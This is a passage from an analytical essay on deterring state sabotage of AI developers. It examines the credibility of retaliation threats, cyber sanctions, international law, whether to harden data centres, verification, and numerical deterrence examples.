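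He recognises that punishing innocent states could create new enemies, but thinks the risk may be worth taking when the stakes are high and the victim is strong enough. That risk may be tolerable if the suspects are weak, but the main suspects in AI sabotage would include nuclear powers, and an innocent one would see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. A builder that cannot identify the saboteur would be safer using measures that do little harm if its suspicion is wrong, such as removing suspect components, tightening access to its laboratories and asking the suspected governments for an explanation. These would put a guilty state at some disadvantage without giving an innocent one a reason for war.

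## When would a rival believe a threat of retaliation?

A rival is likely to believe a threat of retaliation if it thinks the builder would rather carry out the threat than leave an attack unanswered. An American president could hardly ignore missiles that destroyed a data centre in Indiana, but might well decide that a spoiled training run was not worth a confrontation with China. Threats to retaliate are therefore more believable for open attacks than for covert ones. In the saboteur's calculation, r is its estimate of the chance that the builder retaliates once it has identified the culprit.

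### What makes a threat credible

*Cyber Deterrence Revisited* (Soesanto, 2022) lists four conditions that Martin Libicki of RAND set out for Congress in 2017. The defender must be able to trace an attack, make its red lines clear, convince the attacker that it will respond, and have the means to do so. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025) lists three: capability, credibility and communication. Neither list includes assurance, the rival's confidence that it won't be punished if it holds back. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that every threat needs a matching assurance, because someone who expects punishment either way has no reason to obey.

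The United States and China clearly have the means to hurt each other, though their cyber capabilities are less certain. A state can test a missile in public, but if it demonstrates a cyber capability, its target will patch the flaw that made the attack possible, as Booth and Reddie (2026) explain in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* The rival therefore has to guess what the builder could do. Libicki saw an advantage in this uncertainty, remarking that American hackers' real abilities matter less as long as other countries believe those hackers can do magic.

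The will to retaliate is harder to establish. In a 2011 US Defense Department war game, the enemy team launched cyberattacks before any conventional fighting. The leader of the American side's defence judged none of them serious enough to answer. Yet the American side refused to launch its own cyberattacks because it feared a nuclear response. A rival that noticed this caution could attack with little fear of punishment.

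The builder has to deliver its threat before the rival decides whether to attack. In another American war game, in 2010, an imaginary regional power disabled the satellites and networks of a US ally. The American side debated how to deter further attacks, but the enemy's leaders had already weighed the likely response and decided to accept it. The builder must also specify what is forbidden. Vish (2026), in *Cyber Redlines and China*, proposes a red line around systems that have no value to spies, so that the mere presence of a foreign military's hackers would count as a violation. This would suit a data centre's cooling plant or power supply, but not the servers that hold a model, because an intruder there could plausibly claim that it only wanted to copy the model.

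Assurance depends on whether the builder would impose the penalty anyway. If the United States would restrict trade with China whether or not China attacked, the threat of restrictions gives China no reason to hold back. Vish therefore wants penalties that the government can easily impose and lift. The United States already limits the sale of advanced chips to China, so it can no longer threaten to introduce those limits, but it can threaten to tighten them or offer to relax them.

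### Commitment and chance

Schelling argued that a threat becomes more believable when the person making it gives up the freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy expects it to fight. The American garrison in West Berlin had a similar effect during the Cold War. It was far too small to hold the city, but a Soviet attack would have killed American soldiers, and no president could have ignored their deaths.

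An AI builder could copy the garrison by stationing government guards at its most important data centres. It could also pass a law that imposes certain sanctions automatically once investigators name a culprit. Both measures would raise r, but they would also make it harder for the government to change its mind. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an American company and had no government backing. A foreign victim that had committed itself to retaliating against the source of any attack might have punished the United States for an accident. Baliga and colleagues' model suggests that it is safer to commit to retaliating often when the evidence is strong and never when it is moderate.

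No sane government would deliberately start a nuclear war over a data centre. Its rival knows this, so it wouldn't believe a threat to do so. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described an alternative, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. A state can threaten a step that might lead to a war neither side wants, such as putting its forces on alert or carrying out a small strike. Even a rival that is sure the state would never choose war can believe this threat, because the two sides might lose control of events.

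The first section's example shows how even a small chance of war can deter sabotage. With G = 100, p = 0.6, c = 5 and q = 0.4, the expected gain from sabotage is 60, or 55 after subtracting the cost of the operation. To deter it, r × L must exceed 55 ÷ 0.4 = 137.5. A punishment that inflicts a loss of 10 is therefore too small, even if it is certain to follow. If war would inflict a loss of 1,000, the threat is sufficient once the saboteur sees a chance of about 14 per cent that retaliation will lead to war.

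Schelling's method works only if the risk is real, and the builder runs that risk too. It would be endangering its own cities to protect a lead in AI, possibly after blaming the wrong state. The method therefore makes most sense after an attack so large and open that the builder already has good reason to fear a war.

### Choosing a punishment

| Punishment | Does it hurt enough? | Does it arrive soon enough? | Can both sides keep it limited? |
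|---|---|---|---|
| Indictments and sanctions | Rarely | Often only after years | Yes |
| Cyber retaliation | Sometimes, but the damage is usually temporary | Quickly if the builder already has access | Probably |
| Sabotage in kind | Only if the saboteur values its own AI programme highly | Quickly for missiles, slowly for covert methods | Uncertain |
| Military force | Yes | Within days | Doubtful between nuclear powers |

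Criminal charges against a foreign intelligence officer seldom lead to a trial, because the officer can stay at home. One exception is Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer whom Belgium arrested in 2018 and sent to the United States, where a jury convicted him of economic espionage in 2021. His case may worry other officers who travel, but it did little harm to the Chinese government. Richard Harknett and Michael Fischerkeller, two advocates of persistent engagement whom Soesanto quotes, think that adding such penalties to a list of weak options only shows that a state cannot credibly impose anything worse.

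Broader trade measures would hurt more. Vish suggests enforcing the American law against imports made with Uyghur forced labour more strictly, or trying harder to intercept sanctioned oil on its way to China. A government can adjust both in small steps, and neither is likely to start a war. But importers and consumers at home would share the cost, so China might expect the measures to be mild or brief.

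Cyber retaliation can cause disruption without killing anyone, and the attacker can sometimes reverse it. To retaliate quickly, however, the builder's hackers need to be inside the rival's networks already. Hurel and Mott mention reports that the United States has placed offensive tools in the Russian power grid. Such access makes a threat easier to carry out but gives the other side another reason to fear an attack. The damage also tends to be temporary. Hurel and Mott doubt that cyber weapons can threaten anything comparable to a nuclear strike, because they do less harm and stop working once the target fixes the flaw they exploit.

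Sabotage in kind is appealing because it imposes the same type of loss, a training run, and could also stop the saboteur from using the delay to catch up. But it does little harm to a saboteur with a small AI programme. Suppose the saboteur values its own programme at 20 and the builder could destroy half that value. The loss of 10 is far below the 137.5 needed for deterrence in the example. If the programme were worth 400, the loss would be 200, and a 69 per cent chance of retaliation would be enough.

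Russia has less to lose than China from retaliation against its AI programme. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, a Kremlin-aligned university puts Russia as much as three to five years behind the leaders in AI. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex will therefore barely affect the global AI race, however much they inconvenience Russians. For the same reason, an American threat to wreck Russia's AI programme would be a poor way to deter Russia from sabotaging America's.

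Retaliation against data centres had little visible deterrent effect during the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes a strike on 11 March that hit a data centre linked to Bank Sepah in Tehran and disrupted pay for the Iranian military. The same day, a news outlet affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that Iran planned to attack. iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou* reports that the United States fired on an Iranian data centre (possibly the same one) in response to Iran's attacks, and that Iran said it had attacked Amazon again in July. Both sides were already at war, so this was a hard test for any threat of retaliation.

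Military force can do enough harm to deter a rival, but the rival may doubt that the builder would use it. In January 2018 the *New York Times* reported that a draft of American nuclear policy would allow a nuclear response to devastating non-nuclear attacks on infrastructure, including the most crippling cyberattacks. The political scientist Amy Zegart, whom Soesanto quotes, questioned whether the United States would launch nuclear weapons after a cyberattack of any size.

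A conventional strike on a hacking unit's headquarters or a data centre is more believable, but it is uncertain whether two nuclear powers could stop there. India and Pakistan fought with missiles, artillery and aircraft from 7 to 10 May 2025, after a terrorist attack that India blamed on Pakistan, and then stopped. Such fighting can therefore end quickly, but one four-day conflict between India and Pakistan is weak evidence of what would happen if American missiles landed in China.

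### What punishing hackers has achieved

Western governments have punished state hackers many times without reducing their activity much, although most of the punishments were mild. By early 2022 the US Treasury had imposed cyber-related sanctions on nearly 200 people and companies from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Soesanto finds that none of the four countries had discernibly reduced its operations against the United States. He also quotes the British government's admission in its 2022 cyber strategy that its approach "does not yet seem to have fundamentally altered the risk calculus for attackers".

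Later research on sanctions is slightly more favourable. Computer Weekly reported in December 2025 that a study by RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that sanctions rarely stop an operation outright but can make hacking riskier and less profitable. That matters more to criminals than to an intelligence service with a government budget. Even doubling c, the cost of the operation, makes little difference to the saboteur's calculation when the delay is worth far more.

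Cyber retaliation has temporarily set back hostile groups. US Cyber Command disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation, around the 2018 midterm elections and interfered with the criminal network Trickbot before the 2020 election, but both recovered. In 2019 someone, possibly the CIA, published the tools and victim list of Oilrig, an Iranian hacking group. Oilrig had to rebuild much of its equipment, but within months it was producing entirely new malware. Soesanto thinks the exposure may have forced the group to innovate.

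He knows of only one hacking group that vanished after public exposure, the Chinese group APT3, in 2017, after anonymous researchers published its members' identities. No government led the effort, and nobody outside China knows whether its members stopped hacking or joined other teams.

Failure to carry out a threat can make later threats less believable. In mid-2021 President Biden warned Russia that the United States would take countermeasures if it continued to shelter ransomware gangs. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States needed its sanctions to punish the invasion. According to Vish, ransomware attacks on American infrastructure had surged again by 2023 without the promised response. An AI builder could also find it hard to carry out its threats, because it would want to use its trade measures for many other purposes.

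The most relevant case for AI is Volt Typhoon, Western investigators' name for a group of Chinese state hackers. The group specialises in pre-positioning, which means gaining access to a system now to damage it later. American officials believe that it wants to disrupt power, water and transport to slow a US military mobilisation. China denies involvement. In February 2024 several governments warned in a joint advisory that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years (Australian Cyber Security Centre, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*).

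The security company Dragos found that Volt Typhoon kept attacking American utilities throughout 2025, after its campaign had become public, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* (February 2026). Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, said that there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". Large electricity companies can search for the intruders, but he expects that many water companies will never have the skill to do so. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (October 2026) passed on a warning from American agencies to data centre developers that state-sponsored hackers were still pre-positioning themselves in critical infrastructure.

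This is strong evidence that exposure alone does not deter a determined state, but weaker evidence about severe punishment, because nobody has tried it. Hurel and Mott note that governments have mostly responded to pre-positioning by naming the culprit, issuing advice and repairing the compromised networks they know about. States also hesitate to punish hacking harshly because they do it themselves. Siebens and Pytlak make this point about espionage, and the reported American tools in Russia's grid suggest that it applies to pre-positioning too.

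### Why success is hard to see

Chinese hackers inside American utilities have not, as far as anyone knows, caused a major blackout. China may fear the American response, or it may just as well be saving its access for a war over Taiwan, in which case it would have held back without any threat. The lack of an attack does not show which explanation is right.

People who study deterrence disagree about what an absence of attacks shows. Vish thinks the United States has largely deterred foreign states from the kind of attack that criminals use to shut down hospitals. Soesanto considers this sort of reasoning circular, because the lack of attacks is both the evidence that deterrence worked and the thing deterrence is meant to explain. A 2018 US State Department report, quoted by Siebens and Pytlak, set two goals for cyber deterrence: a continued absence of cyberattacks amounting to a use of force,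 and a long-lasting reduction in less serious ones. The first goal has arguably been met and the second has not, but only the second would have shown a change, since the first was for an existing absence to continue.

Healey (2024) is more optimistic, arguing that cyber deterrence should be easier to measure than nuclear deterrence because states interact in cyberspace all the time. If the number and severity of attacks fall after a government changes its policy, the policy may be working. This method suits common attacks, such as those on utilities. An AI builder would learn much less from it, since there may be only one or two serious sabotage attempts, and the builder may mistake even those for accidents.

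Booth and Reddie tried to observe deterrence directly with a war game called Tantalus. Each player secretly chose an action, received any threats from the other players, and could then change the plan. Booth and Reddie counted a success for deterrence when a player who had chosen to attack dropped the idea after a relevant threat. The data cover 394 games with 1,090 players.

In Booth and Reddie's study, players threatened with retaliation were just as likely to abandon a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional one. Yet players made threats much less often when they faced a possible cyberattack, and Booth and Reddie conclude that governments may be neglecting a useful way to deter such attacks. Threats of cyber retaliation worked less well than nuclear threats.

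The result is encouraging for a builder that worries about hackers, but a player risks only losing a game, which is much less than the power or country a head of government may lose. Threats in Tantalus also reached their target after it had decided to attack and before it did so, and a real builder seldom knows when that moment has come. The experiment is better evidence that people treat cyber and conventional attacks alike than that any particular threat would stop China from sabotaging an AI laboratory.

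### Private companies, foreign sites and frightened rivals

Frontier AI programmes belong mostly to companies, which gives a rival reasons to doubt a government's threats. The government would have to explain to its voters why it was risking a conflict over a private firm's lost training run. The government may also hear about the attack late if the company fears for its share price or hopes the fault was an accident.

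Private companies might retaliate themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) says the strategy the White House released in March suggests that companies will directly engage malicious hackers. The paper lists questions the strategy leaves open, including who would approve the targets and what methods companies could use. A rival attacked by an AI company's hackers might not know whether the American government had ordered the attack or when it would end, which would make it harder to keep the punishment limited.

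A threat to retaliate may also be less believable when the data centre is on allied soil, because the builder may want to retaliate when the host country, which has to live next to the attacker, does not. Iran struck American companies' sites in the Gulf even though the United States was already bombing Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations article reports that in October 2026 Iran's security chief again named data centres as targets if the fighting resumed. It also notes reports that the Emirates are reconsidering their plans for the huge Stargate campus. Companies and host governments evidently do not regard American threats as enough protection.

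The most serious difficulty arises when the rival fears subjugation. If greater fear raises G from 100 to 400 in the first section's example, the required value of r × L rises from 137.5 to 587.5. Sanctions, cyberattacks and the loss of a few data centres might all fall below this, even if the rival were sure that sabotage would lead to them. Only retaliation close to war would be severe enough, and the rival has most reason to doubt a threat of war.

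Assurance is also weakest in this case, because nobody could hold the builder to its promises once it had superintelligence. A threat of limited punishment can still lead such a rival to choose a small, reversible operation over a large one, or to wait until it is more certain of the danger. But the rival is unlikely to give up sabotage altogether if it believes its independence is at stake.

### Should an attack on a company count as an attack on the country?

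In her March 2026 CSIS article, Emily Harding proposes that the United States treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. She would not publish a list of the companies, so that the government could protect many of them without having to respond to every attack. She also wants the government to answer the first test of the policy with "decisive force".

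The proposed declaration addresses the doubt about private ownership, because a president who ignored an attack after such a declaration would lose face, much as a president would have after the loss of the Berlin garrison. Schelling thought this kind of reputation was one of the few things worth fighting for. The declaration might be especially useful for sites in the United States, where a rival already expects a strong response to missiles but may be unsure of the response to a raid on a power station or a destructive hack.

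The policy's breadth is a weakness. "Assets" could include a flagship training site in Texas, a small office in Dubai, or a cable on the seabed, and few rivals would believe the United States would fight equally hard for all of them. Iran alone declared eighteen technology companies to be legitimate targets, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. The promise of decisive force in the first test also conflicts with the policy's deliberate vagueness. If the first attack does minor damage to a company the government never meant to protect, the president has to either respond excessively or admit early that the policy was a bluff.

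A narrower threat would be easier to believe. The government could say it would respond to the destruction of any frontier training site or chip factory, without specifying how. Neither threat would do much to deter data poisoning or sabotage by a disloyal employee, because the builder would still have to discover the attack and prove who was behind it.

The United States does not appear to have adopted Harding's proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the March 2026 strategy lists data centres among the critical infrastructure the government should protect first, and commits it to using every instrument of national power against hostile hackers. The strategy contains no separate pledge about AI companies, and the White House released it without the action plan officials had promised. Vish finds its language about imposing costs fiercer than that of any earlier strategy.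 She adds that the United States had already said repeatedly, alone and with allies, that it was ready to use force against a cyberattack serious enough to count as an armed attack. That older policy presumably covers an AI company's data centre, but a rival would have to infer this.

### What the law allows

International law affects a threat's credibility because a rival knows that a builder with a good legal case can expect more support from its allies. The law permits the most responses after an open, violent attack and very few after a quiet one.

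The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, examines whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI by corrupting its training data. They conclude that no rule makes cyber sabotage illegal in itself. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, which plainly covers bombing a data centre but probably not data poisoning. Destructive hacking falls between the two, and states have not agreed on the threshold at which it counts as force. Many lawyers think that Stuxnet crossed that threshold, but no state has officially said so.

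The rule of non-intervention covers some sabotage that involves no force. A state breaks it by coercing another state in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting data could qualify if the saboteur meant to dictate the victim's actions or deprive it of a protected right, but that a carefully designed operation might not. They also reject the most likely excuse for using force to stop AI development, which is self-defence, because developing AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack. They were writing about American operations against China, but the same reasoning would apply to Chinese operations against American companies.

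The builder's lawful responses depend on which rule the saboteur has broken.

| What the saboteur did | What the builder may do | What it must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Broke no rule | Unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats | Nothing in law, though allies will want reasons |
| Broke a rule, such as non-intervention | Also countermeasures | That the state it punishes was responsible |
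| Carried out an armed attack | Also force in self-defence | The same, with evidence that can withstand close scrutiny |

Countermeasures are normally illegal acts, such as disrupting a rival's government network or suspending a treaty obligation, that international law allows in response to another state's earlier breach. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Countermeasures must not involve force, must be proportionate, and must aim to make the other state comply with the law again. The builder must end them once the other state complies. If the builder targets the wrong state, it breaks the law, even if it acted in good faith.

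Self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, which most states understand as a particularly grave use of force. The United States takes the broader view that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. Either way, the response has to be necessary and proportionate. Force meant purely as punishment for a finished attack is illegal, so the builder would have to argue that it was preventing further attacks. An attack on an American company's site in the Gulf is primarily an attack on the host country, so the United States would have a stronger legal case for using force there if the host asked for help.

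To attribute sabotage to a state, a builder has to show that the saboteur was an organ of the state, such as an intelligence agency, or was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Tracing a hack to a contractor is not enough without evidence of who gave the orders. The law has no agreed percentage of certainty for attribution.

In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the International Court of Justice demanded strong proof of who was responsible for an attack. The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The court rejected its claim of self-defence, partly because the evidence did not establish that Iran was responsible. It called the evidence about the mine highly suggestive but not conclusive. The ruling came 15 years after the 1988 strikes and had few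 consequences for the United States, which suggests that the law would do little to restrain a frightened government. Allies deciding whether to join in sanctions might care more about meeting the court's standard of proof.

### Combining defences with threats

Defences and threats work best together because they discourage different kinds of attack. Threats are weakest against quiet sabotage, which the builder may never trace and the law may not forbid, while ordinary security is weakest against missiles. If the builder blocks the quiet methods, the saboteur is left with larger, more visible ones. A government can more easily trace those attacks, justify a response and persuade its rival that it will carry it out.

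In an invented example, a saboteur chooses between a quiet operation and an open attack. The quiet operation costs 10, has a 50 per cent chance of success and would cause a delay worth 100. The open attack costs 20, has an 80 per cent chance of success and would cause a delay worth 200. If the builder threatens retaliation, the expected punishment is 228 for the open attack but only 5 for the quiet operation, because the builder probably won't identify the culprit or dare to respond strongly. Good security reduces the quiet operation's chance of success to 5 per cent but does nothing against the open attack.

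| What the builder has | Net gain from quiet sabotage | Net gain from open attack | Saboteur's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defences nor threats | 40 | 140 | Open attack |
| Threats only | 35 | −88 | Quiet sabotage |
| Defences only | −5 | 140 | Open attack |
| Both | −10 | −88 | No attack |

Combining threats of retaliation with defences prevents both open and quiet attacks. Threats alone only lead the saboteur to attack quietly instead of openly, and defences alone leave an open attack as attractive as before. The combination also lets the builder's government make fewer threats, because it can reserve its most serious warnings for attacks that would be hard to ignore and leave security staff to deal with the minor intrusions it would probably never punish.

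An explosion is easy to notice, but the Nord Stream investigation showed that the people responsible can be hard to find. A well-placed insider could also do serious damage quietly, even at a well-protected laboratory. The builder should therefore focus most on methods that are both destructive and deniable, such as small teams with explosives, tampered equipment and staff under a rival's control.

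Whether the combination deters an attack also depends on how frightened the saboteur is. In the example, an open attack becomes worthwhile again once the delay is worth more than 248 ÷ 0.8 = 310, which is 55% more than the original 200. A rival that valued the delay at 800 would attack openly despite the expected punishment.

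## Do stronger defences make an attack more or less likely?

Stronger defences probably make covert sabotage less likely, but they can make a missile strike more likely if a rival state is already very frightened. The risk of a strike is greatest while the defences are unfinished. Supporters of MAIM, which relies on threats of sabotage, therefore want dangerous AI projects to stay vulnerable. Opponents reply that a vulnerable project invites theft and blackmail.

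### Why protection can look like a threat

Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI programmes in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. An AI developer that spends billions on burying a data centre may fear terrorists, or it may be planning something that its rivals would bomb it for, and the construction looks the same to them in either case. Hendrycks and colleagues add that even rumours of fortification can cause alarm, even if the fortification would never work.

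Hendrycks and colleagues compare fortifying large data centres with missile defence in the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union each held back from a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. A state with a good missile shield might strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its victim had left. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the two countries limited themselves to two defended sites each, later reduced to one. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to reach similar understandings not to fortify their largest data centres.

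The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows that governments can learn to see a defensive system as a threat. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that such systems could be a threat. Kosygin answered that defence was moral and attack immoral, but his government signed the treaty five years later.

Cold War strategists wanted cities to stay exposed, but they wanted missiles protected in concrete silos and submarines, because a state whose missiles could survive an attack had no need to launch them in a hurry. A hardened data centre could resemble either a missile shield over cities or a silo. The two governments could honestly disagree about which it is, since a rival that expects the AI inside to give the builder total dominance will see a shield, while a builder that needs the AI to defend its own networks will see a silo.

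A ban on fortification would also be difficult to apply to everything that makes sabotage harder. Satellites could detect the huge radars that a missile shield needed, and they can detect a bunker under construction, but not staff vetting or better software.

### When only missiles are left

*Against racing to AGI* also warns that leading AI projects may become so resistant to hackers and insiders that rivals could threaten them only with missiles. A state might then fire missiles at a site in the mistaken belief that its opponent was training its most advanced system there, perhaps because the opponent had started to hide its work. A hacker who made the same mistake would be much less likely to start a nuclear war.

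Good security against theft could also make an attack more likely. If China is keeping up by stealing American models, it may have more reason to attack once it can no longer steal them.

The previous section's example shows when security leads a rival to switch from quiet sabotage to an open attack. The table uses the same costs, punishments and chances of success, but varies how frightened the rival is. A more frightened rival values delay more, and the delay from an open attack is still worth twice as much as the delay from quiet sabotage.

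| Value of the delay from an open attack | Rival's choice if security is weak | Rival's choice if security is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Quiet sabotage | No attack |
| 400 | Quiet sabotage | Open attack |
| 800 | Open attack | Open attack |

Strong security prevents attacks by the least frightened rivals and doesn't change what the most frightened ones do. It makes rivals in between, who value delaying the builder at roughly 310 to 424, use missiles instead of quiet sabotage. The figures are invented, but such a range will exist whenever some rivals are willing to attack openly but would rather do it quietly. A builder can't easily tell which kind of rival it has.

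### What weak security costs

Weak security is dangerous too. A rival that steals a model can catch up without paying for the research, and it may guard the model badly. Rivals would also have little reason to reserve threats of sabotage for projects that truly frighten them. If such a threat persuades a builder to stop one project, the rival may try it again to win looser export controls on chips.

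Frequent small attacks can also start a crisis. Suppose each serious intrusion has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dangerous confrontation, because the victim misreads it or retaliates against the wrong state. After 50 intrusions, the chance of at least one confrontation is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent. MAIM's supporters are right that a quiet operation is safer than a missile strike, but a builder with weak security may suffer dozens of quiet operations.

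Supporters of MAIM still want AI companies to maintain some security. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to protect model weights from terrorists and small hostile states. As Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, security therefore has to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing models, but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and sabotage it.

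On RAND's scale, this would mean stopping at about level 3. That would be hard to sustain, because a flaw that lets in Chinese intelligence also lets in anyone else who finds it, including Russia or North Korea. Criminals can also acquire state tools. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool from the US National Security Agency, and within three months other attackers had used it in NotPetya and in WannaCry, another very damaging attack. AI systems that find software flaws could further narrow the gap between criminals and states.

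A builder could more easily protect its networks and staff but leave its buildings exposed to long-range missiles, since few criminals have them. Almost no one except major powers could then attack its programme. *Against racing to AGI* warns about this situation, in which rivals have no mild way to interfere.

Hendrycks and colleagues also briefly mention a joint off-switch that states could use to halt dangerous projects. It might let a rival stop a training run without bombing anything. But each government would worry that the other would use the switch for commercial advantage, and the switch would be an obvious target for hackers.

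### Delaney's two lists

Delaney gives separate advice to people who prefer a slowdown enforced by threats of sabotage and to people who prefer the United States to race ahead.

| If you prefer a mutual slowdown | If you prefer an American lead |
|---|---|
| Build data centres in remote places, away from critical military and civilian sites | Harden data centres and learn to train across many sites |
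| Do not aim for level 5 security | Commit credibly to severe retaliation for sabotage |
| Make China more aware of the dangers of a race | Convince China that the United States will not use its lead to crush it |
| Prepare plans for stopping a rival's project | |

Denial and punishment are both in the right-hand column. Someone who wants rivals to slow each other down could reasonably see good defences and credible threats as obstacles. Delaney's choice between the columns depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to keep superintelligence under control, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States.

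In an invented example, a future with AI under control is worth 100 if the United States dominates it and 70 if the United States and China share it. Every other outcome, including nuclear war, is worth nothing. Enforcing a slowdown carries a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war. A pessimist thinks developers have a 20 per cent chance of keeping superintelligence under control in a race and a 60 per cent chance after a slowdown. This makes the race worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 and the slowdown worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 70 ≈ 38. An optimist who puts those chances at 80 and 90 per cent values the race at 80 and the slowdown at about 57. The two therefore disagree about whether to harden data centres, even though they agree about China and the risk of war.

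The example favours racing because it assumes that a race cannot cause a war. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in a world of mutual sabotage threats and in one where the US government races for control of AI. *Against racing to AGI* leaves open which brings the greater nuclear risk. So fear of war alone is a poor reason to choose one column over the other.

Some of Delaney's recommendations suit both groups. Research on verification (checking whether a state is keeping an agreement) would make a slowdown possible without committing anyone to it. Research on keeping AI under control would shorten any slowdown that proved necessary.

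### The years before the defences are finished

Suppose that in January 2027 a builder announces hardened sites that will open at the end of 2030. Its rival is unsure whether the builder wants to dominate it, but expects to know by 2032, when it would still be early enough to attack. Delaying the programme is worth 400 units to the rival if its fears are right and nothing if they are wrong. The rival would lose 100 units by attacking, counting the expected retaliation. An attack has a 60 per cent chance of success against the present sites but only 10 per cent against the hardened ones.

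If the builder left its sites as they were, the rival could wait until 2032 and attack only if its fears proved justified. Once the hardened sites open, an attack has an expected gain of 0.1 × 400 = 40, which is less than the 100 the rival loses by attacking. The rival therefore has to decide by the end of 2030, before it knows whether those fears are justified. If it thinks the chance of a bid for dominance is s, its expected net gain from attacking is s × 0.6 × 400 − 100, which is positive when s is above about 42 per cent.

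The announcement may also increase s. A rival that had put s at 25 per cent might raise its estimate to 45 per cent after seeing the plans, and attack a builder it would otherwise have left alone. The rival can keep watching until late 2030 before deciding whether to attack, because the existing sites stay equally exposed until the new ones open.

Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which it built inside a mountain, is the best real example of how stronger defences affect the likelihood of an attack. Around 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which an Israeli attack could no longer stop its nuclear programme. This created pressure to attack early, and Israel considered doing so but held back. The mountain protected the plant from Israel for years, and it operated for more than a decade before the United States bombed it in June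 2025 with bunker-busting weapons that Israel did not have.

The builder can change the rival's choice by hardening its sites gradually or by allowing inspections. In the table, gradual construction lowers the rival's chance of success only to 40 per cent by 2032. Inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of discovering a bid for dominance before the hardened sites open.

| What the builder does | Rival's chance of success if it waits for the truth | Suspicion above which it attacks without waiting |
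|---|---|---|
| Leaves its sites as they are | 60% | None |
| Opens all the hardened sites at once | 10% | 42% |
| Hardens its sites gradually | 40% | 56% |
| Opens them all at once, with inspections | 60% if inspectors discover a bid in time, otherwise 10% | 88% |

Building defences gradually gives the rival less reason to attack now, because it can still attack later if it has to, but the builder stays vulnerable for longer. The builder could add concrete in steps too small to provoke an attack, just as it could with computing power.

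Inspections help most in this example because they let the rival learn what it wants to know while it still has time to act. But they are risky for the builder, since an inspector who learns what a site does may also learn how to damage it. If the inspectors find a forbidden project, they also give the rival a good reason to attack.

Secrecy could remove the deadline, because a rival that doesn't know about the new sites has no reason to hurry. But it is hard to hide a gigawatt power supply and thousands of construction workers, and a hidden bunker looks more suspicious than an announced one. If discovering it raised the rival's suspicion to 70 per cent, attacking would be worth 0.7 × 240 − 100 = 68. Defences also can't deter a rival that doesn't know about them. And a rival that expects builders to hide such sites may attack a builder that has none, as Debs and Monteiro's work on hidden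 weapons programmes suggests.

Secrecy suits measures that outsiders cannot see. A builder can vet its staff, separate its networks and store spare parts, then announce the improvements once they are in place. The rival learns that covert sabotage is likely to fail, but gets no advance warning that might prompt it to attack before the defences are ready. More visible measures, such as bunkers and air defences, are better suited to advance notice and inspection.

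### Giving the rival less to fear

Verification could reassure a rival without exposing the programme to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a data centre's code and commands and report only whether it was creating a dangerous new model. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. A human inspector might leave with commercial or military secrets. But both governments would have to trust the AI inspector, and each would suspect the other of having tampered with it.

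Verification also needs enforcement. *Against racing to AGI* represents the usual argument for racing as a game in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to a race. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but if we take them literally, we can calculate the penalty needed to deter violations. A state gains 1 by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, so the penalty must be more than 2 if inspections catch half of all violations, or just over 1.1 if they catch 90 per cent. The paper suggests severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but notes that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement strong enough to restrain a state seeking dominance.

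An agreement could focus on the activities that rivals fear most. For example, a builder might promise not to let AI systems develop their successors without human researchers, and allow inspectors to check. It could then harden its sites with less risk of provoking an attack, because the rival would know that the work inside was permitted. Even Hendrycks and Khoja might not see hostile intent in hardening by a builder that accepted inspections.

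Promises about the distant future are less useful, because nothing would bind the builder to them once it had overwhelming power. Early benefits might be more convincing, such as access to new medicines or civilian AI systems as the builder develops them. The rival would at least keep what it had already received. Barnett and Scher list benefit-sharing and credible promises of non-aggression among the questions that still need research.

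### Shared suppliers and shared rules

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the American political scientist Joseph Nye described two ways to discourage cyberattacks besides denial and punishment. One is entanglement, where an attack would also hurt the attacker because its interests are tied to the victim's. The other is norms, shared rules that would damage an attacker's reputation if it broke them.

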